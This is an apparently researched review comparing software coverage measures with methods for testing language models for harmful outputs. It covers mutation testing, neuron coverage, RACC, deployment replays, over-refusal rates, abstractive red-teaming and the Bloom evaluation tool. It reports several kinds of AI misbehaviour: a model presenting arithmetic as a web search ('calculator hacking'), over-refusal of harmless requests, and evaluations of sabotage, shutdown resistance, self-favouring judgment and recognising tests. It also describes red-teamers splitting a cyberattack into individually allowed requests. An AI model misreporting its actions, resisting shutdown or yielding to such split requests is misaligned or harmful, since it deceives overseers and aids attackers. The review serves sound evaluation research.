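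Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of mutants in executed code that the tests killed, which measures how thoroughly tests check the code they run. For one database program, this share tended to fall as coverage rose (a correlation of −0.35), because the test sets with more coverage ran a lot of code without checking it closely. Stricter types of coverage predicted the tests' effectiveness no better than statement coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore question a US aviation standard that requires a particularly strict type for the most critical aircraft software. However, results from random subsets of tests for office and database programs are weak evidence about aircraft software.

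The study assumed that any mutant that survived all the developers' tests was equivalent, meaning it behaved the same as the original program. This excluded 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, some of which probably did behave differently in ways the tests missed.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, came to a more favourable conclusion. It examined whether developers can use coverage to judge the one set of tests they usually have, since they seldom choose between many sets for one program. Across 250 Java projects, statement coverage predicted the share of mutants killed better than the stricter measures did, and taking the number of tests into account did not improve the prediction. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a reply by a mutation-testing researcher, emphasises that Inozemtseva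 and Holmes also found a strong relation between coverage and effectiveness when they did not hold suite size fixed.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, give the fullest reply in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that comparing random test sets of equal size does not match how developers work, because developers write tests to exercise the program's behaviour and the number of tests is a result. Since size and coverage rise together, holding size fixed also removes most of the variation in coverage, which is bound to weaken the remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection.

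They identify a further statistical problem with studies that record only whether a set of tests catches one particular bug. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score cannot exceed about 0.8, and the limit falls to 0.58 if 90% of the sets catch the bug. In their data, 23 of 6,068 tests could detect one real bug. A random tenth of all the tests catches that bug 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure would appear only moderately correlated with success. This objection does not apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants each set caught.

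Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a fairer comparison on 231 real bugs. They built test sets by adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the bug. Until they reached full coverage, they also did at least as well as sets chosen to kill more mutants. After that, no further test could increase coverage, and the best strategy was to add tests that killed more mutants.

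Coverage is therefore more useful for deciding where to test next than for grading the tests already done. Inozemtseva and Holmes similarly recommend using it to find neglected parts of a program. Testers looking for harmful completions have good reason to search a category they haven't searched yet, but a company that sets them a target of 95% coverage will encourage them to choose easy categories and stop early.

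The usefulness of mutation scores depends on whether planted bugs resemble real ones, which software researchers can check against records of bugs that developers have fixed. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, did this with 357 real bugs. They found a moderate to strong correlation between detecting planted bugs and detecting real ones, and the correlation remained when they controlled for code coverage. AuditBench's planted behaviours have not been compared with natural failures in this way.

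### Looking inside the network

Code coverage is almost useless for testing a neural network, because a single prompt can execute nearly all of the code. A language model runs the same code to write a cake recipe as to write a threat. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* for DeepXplore, a system for testing neural networks. A neuron is a unit inside the network that outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Later variants divide each neuron's range of values into intervals and count how many the tests reach, or record which neurons are the most active in each layer.

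An unexecuted branch is untested code, but an active neuron is harder to interpret because one neuron can take part in many unrelated computations. Critics of neuron coverage found that some of its variants correlated too weakly with network quality. Most of this research concerned image recognition.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, published in October, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to language models ranging from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to a version of LLaMA with 7 billion. In one experiment, they made small changes to texts that the models had to classify. Only some of these changes caused errors. If neuron coverage reveals errors, it should rise more for the changes that cause them, but the difference was only 0.32%. Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new.

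The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 configurations they reflected how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 they reflected how evenly the inputs were divided among categories. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests produced slightly more inputs that caused errors, a gain of 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. Ren and colleagues conclude that these criteria can assess simple diversity but are largely ineffective for finding errors. They studied mostly older, small models and ordinary language tasks rather than harmful requests.

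*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, which are designed for harmful requests. These criteria track patterns of activity related to safety instead of counting all neurons equally.

1. Run 100 harmful prompts from a range of categories through the model, and record the activity in its middle layers.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, to reduce this activity to 64 directions.
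3. For each test prompt x, measure its activity along each direction j as fj(x) = vj · (h(x) − μ), where h(x) is the model's activity, μ is the average activity for the 100 prompts and vj is the direction.
4. Calculate six coverage scores from these values.

The simplest score is the share of the 64 directions along which at least one test prompt exceeds a threshold. A second counts the directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and a third counts the levels of intensity that the tests reach along each direction. The remaining three concern combinations: pairs of directions that are active together, how many of 32 clusters the prompts reach, and how many clusters have a prompt far from their centre.

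Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three open 7-billion-parameter models. They started with harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, then added other kinds of prompts. The score on a good criterion should rise most for successful jailbreaks and hardly at all for rewordings or harmless prompts. The table shows the average change across the models for the six RACC scores and five older neuron criteria.

| Prompts added to the set | RACC scores | Neuron criteria |
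|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |

The neuron criteria rose most for the harmless prompts, which differ from the other prompts but are worthless as safety tests. Basic neuron coverage barely changed, because the original prompts had already activated at least 99% of the neurons. RACC scores were much less affected by rewordings and harmless prompts. They separated successful jailbreaks from other harmful prompts less well, with a difference of only about two percentage points. The simplest of the six RACC scores rose slightly more for the ordinary harmful prompts (5.18%) than for the jailbreaks (5.01%). On a second benchmark, ORBench-Toxic, the average RACC score rose by 17.9% for jailbreaks. RACC scores also rose when sets of 100 prompts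 covered ten types of harm instead of two or five.

RACC is still a form of prompt-based coverage. It measures the model's internal activity in response to a request, so a set of prompts could score highly even if the model refused every one. The 64 directions come from 100 harmful prompts, and a harm absent from those prompts may have no direction of its own. RACC also requires access to the model's internal activity. It is probably most useful for removing redundant prompts from a large collection before an expensive test.

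### Why harm has no list of branches

Most ideas from software testing have a counterpart in tests of language models, but each comparison breaks down somewhere.

| Software testing | Tests for harmful completions | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Harm category | The code determines the branches, but people choose the categories |
| Path | Conversation, or an agent's sequence of actions | Users can phrase each step in countless ways |
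| Code that no input can execute | Unreachable category | Analysis can sometimes prove that code is unreachable, but a failed search proves nothing of the kind |
| Mutant | Planted behaviour | Records of real bugs exist for comparison, but few records of natural failures in models do |
| Category of inputs | Category of completions | A tester can draw inputs from the first but must search for inputs that lead to the second |
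| Unique output | Cluster of completions with similar meaning | A program can compare two outputs exactly, but similarity of meaning is a matter of degree |
| Active neuron | Active neuron or direction | Activity shows how the model processed a prompt, not whether its completion was harmful |

The most important difference for coverage scores is where the total comes from. A software tool can list every branch in a program within seconds, and two testers who use the same definition will get the same list. If coverage is 80%, they know which branches are in the other 20%, and the total changes only when someone edits the code. Harmful completions have no comparable list, because people decide what counts as harm and how finely to divide it. The number of possible completions of a given length is finite but far too large to list, and even a full list would not show which ones are harmful.

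Branch coverage measures only the code that someone wrote. If the programmer of a calendar forgets about leap years, there is no branch for 29 February, and tests can reach 100% branch coverage without trying that date. Hamlet and Taylor describe such missing logic as the most common mistake programmers make. Tests based on the specification (the description of what the program should do) are better at catching it, but only if the specification includes leap years. A list of harmful completions is a specification in this sense, so tests based on it can miss harms that the list omits.

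## What do sampled prompts measure that a search from outputs does not?

Real conversations can reveal harms that are missing from a list of harmful outputs. A sample of these conversations also shows how often a failure happens, while a single prompt that triggers the failure shows only that it can happen.

### How often users meet a failure

The best evidence that sampled prompts can predict harm in use comes from replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and had a grading model check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic to test the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

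OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares misbehaviour rates forecast from replayed conversations with the actual rates after release. Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate of forbidden content changed by at least that factor, the replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. A test built from prompts on which earlier models had failed was right in 7 of 13, about the same as chance.

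For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, against an actual rate of 35.2). In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The behaviour is also a good argument for sampling. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release, without anyone having listed it beforehand. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

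### Refusing harmless requests

A search for harmful completions cannot detect *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a polite refusal belongs to no harm category, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the user asked.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models for both over-refusal and harmful answers. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. It had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers (−0.03), so safer models do not necessarily refuse more harmless prompts. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were 0.8% and 0.16%.

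Over-refusal is much rarer in Anthropic's September 2026 results, which cover harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Without a system prompt, five recent Claude models refused between 0% and 0.59% of these requests. On the Claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, four of the models refused between 0.34% and 1.54%.

These tests left out the classifiers that guard the finished product, which can change the results a lot. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5, one of the models tested, refused 0.01% of the harmless requests. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw the product with its classifiers refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing that in more than 95% of sessions the product never fell back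 on an older model. All three figures can be right, since they come from different prompts and only the last two include the classifiers, but a biologist would find the Vals AI figure the most useful.

The choice of prompts also matters when testing defences. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences against jailbreaks led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points.

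### The same prompts for every model

A fixed sample of prompts gives every model the same test, unlike an attacker that adapts to each model, and outsiders can repeat the test if the prompts are public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned.

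For 11 of the models, Sheahan and Carroll could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an automated auditing program that generates high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97), although they had to use release dates to infer some model names missing from the Petri data. They do not know whether the agreement means that everyday failures predict serious ones or that common faults, such as making up facts, also drive Petri's scores. WildChat is also a poor guide to agents. Its errors in predicting real failure rates were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to agents' work than for other kinds.

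A fixed sample can also show that a new version has got worse, and where. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses to 5.3% of Anthropic's harmful requests, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 would, for instance, decline to name an injection dose but then describe how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5, at 0.5% compared with 1.5%, so the regression matters more to developers who use the model without a system prompt than to people who use the website.

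### Two models and two rankings

Suppose model A has one reachable harm category, and ordinary users trigger it once in 1,000 requests. Model B has five, but only a deliberate search reaches them. Each model gets a million requests a day, and ten users a day search hard enough to get one harmful answer from every reachable category.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in 10,000 sampled requests | 10 | 0 |
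| Categories that a thorough search reaches | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful answers a day to ordinary users | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmful answers a day to deliberate searchers | 10 | 50 |

Sampling ranks B as safer, but searching ranks A higher. A company choosing a model for a public help desk should use the sampling ranking, because it predicts what customers will see. A company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards against weapons development should use the search ranking.

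Neither ranking shows which model does more harm overall. B gives about a twentieth as many harmful answers as A, so it does more harm only if its harmful answers are, on average, more than about 20 times as bad. This is easy to believe if A's one category is insults and B's five categories concern weapons, but not if all six categories are types of insults.

### Searching for kinds of question

A search can also look for failures that ordinary users are likely to meet. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for *query categories*, plain descriptions such as "in Chinese, and about family roles". A fixed set of prompts is often too small to trigger rare failures, and an optimised prompt may be one that nobody will type. A query category covers many possible wordings, so a failure that occurs throughout the category is more likely to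 turn up in use.

The team began with 1.4 million public user queries, about half of them from WildChat, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each in ten short attributes. They used these to train one model that proposes query categories and another that writes realistic queries for a given category. A reward model, r, scores how badly a response breaks one of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The score of a query category c is

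R(c) = [r(x1, y1) + … + r(xk, yk)] / k

where x1 to xk are queries from the category, y1 to yk are the target's responses, and k is 16.

*Category-Level RL* (CRL) trains the first model with reinforcement learning to propose higher-scoring categories. The model that writes the queries does not change, which helps keep the queries natural. *Query-Category Iteration* (QCI) changes neither model.

1. Write queries from random categories, and keep the five whose responses score worst for the target.
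2. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what the five have in common, in five attributes.
3. Write new queries from different subsets of those attributes, and some from random categories.
4. Keep the five most successful queries found so far, and repeat from step 2.

Each method in the comparison could query the target 102,400 times, and the comparison included a baseline that picks categories at random. The table shows the average score of the best category each method found on two of the models. A higher score means worse violations, and scores are comparable only within a principle.

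| Target | Principle | Random | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No advocacy of AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No support for illegal acts | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No advocacy of AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No support for illegal acts | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

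Both methods beat random choice in every setting. CRL usually ended slightly ahead, but QCI needed fewer queries to find good categories.

Many of the violations came from queries that looked like attempts to provoke them. The team therefore added a filter that gives the lowest possible score to any query that asks too openly for bad behaviour. With the filter, they found failures in seven models, including three Claude models, in response to quite ordinary questions:

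- Llama 3.1 8B, when asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity.
- GPT-4.1 Mini included weapons and other contraband in lists of useful items for surviving prison.
- Claude Opus 4.1, when asked for ten business ideas in the grey market for cars (which is unofficial but legal), often suggested serious crimes such as insurance fraud.
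- Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris for tourists, often complained about "aggressive migrants".

A judge found that about 29% of responses to the Paris questions portrayed migrants as a problem. Replacing any one attribute of the questions with a similar one, such as another language or city, lowered that rate. A developer therefore learns that the failure exists and which features of a question affect it.

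The frequency of such failures in use also depends on how common the queries are. If one query in a million were of the Paris type, a service with 100 million queries a day would give about 29 such answers daily. Rahn and colleagues measure the failure rate but not the share of queries that are of this type. That share may be tiny for the longest descriptions, some of which have more than ten attributes. The scores in the table come from searches without the filter, so they do not show how well the methods find harmless-looking queries.

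Some of the violations are debatable. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule against claiming a life history when it included fond childhood memories in essays in Chinese about the Spring Festival, but a user who asks for a casual essay may want a fictional narrator.

### Starting from a described behaviour

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool from Anthropic, starts from a description of a behaviour and generates situations that might bring it out. It works in four stages.

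1. *Understanding*: a model reads the description and any example conversations, and explains what to look for.
2. *Ideation*: it invents scenarios, each with a user, a setting and instructions for the target.
3. *Rollout*: it plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the target.
4. *Judgment*: a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

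The four released evaluations test whether a model encourages a user's delusions, carries out sabotage on instruction, resists shutdown, or favours itself when acting as a neutral judge. Each of 16 models went through 100 scenarios per behaviour three times, for a total of 19,200 conversations. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's and 0.75 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both figures may be too high, because they had refined the judge's instructions by studying these models' mistakes. In another check, they used hidden instructions to give models ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished the altered models from the originals for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model showed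 just as often.

An elicitation rate of 20% means that a fifth of the invented scenarios brought out the behaviour, which may be far from the rate among users. In the sabotage test, the target is explicitly told to do harm in secret, so the result measures its ability and willingness rather than how often sabotage happens. Results also depend on which model plays the user. One target had been given a habit of growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. GPT-5 barely brought this out when it played the user, while other models did so easily.

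Target models may also detect that the scenarios are artificial. Gupta and colleagues found recurring signs of this in three recent Claude models and Grok 4. In one experiment, removing conversations that seemed unrealistic, invalid or recognisable as tests slightly raised the elicitation rate, so artificial scenarios may hide some failures. Replayed conversations have the advantage of looking more like real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests. They did not test Bloom.

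Jailbreak-Zero's fidelity metric could show whether Bloom's messages are worded like real ones. But a believable message can still describe a situation that almost never arises, so testers would also have to check how often similar conversations occur in real traffic.

### Users who search on purpose

A very rare prompt that always produces a harmful output adds almost nothing to a sampled failure rate, but an attacker who knows the prompt can succeed every time. The prompt may also stop being rare once someone posts it online.

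Real traffic includes some attackers, but they chose their words to get past an earlier model. A replay gives the new model one chance to respond to those words, while a live attacker would try something else after a refusal. Forecasts for large deployments have the same weakness. OpenAI says its method is limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to red-teaming.

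Graders who see one reply at a time would also miss attacks that users split into harmless-looking requests, even if such attacks were common. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, whose testers sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, to attack Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The testers never got a working attack program from the model alone. But in ten sessions they split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining a documented feature. In four of those sessions, a weaker model supplied the missing steps and the testers got a working attack program.
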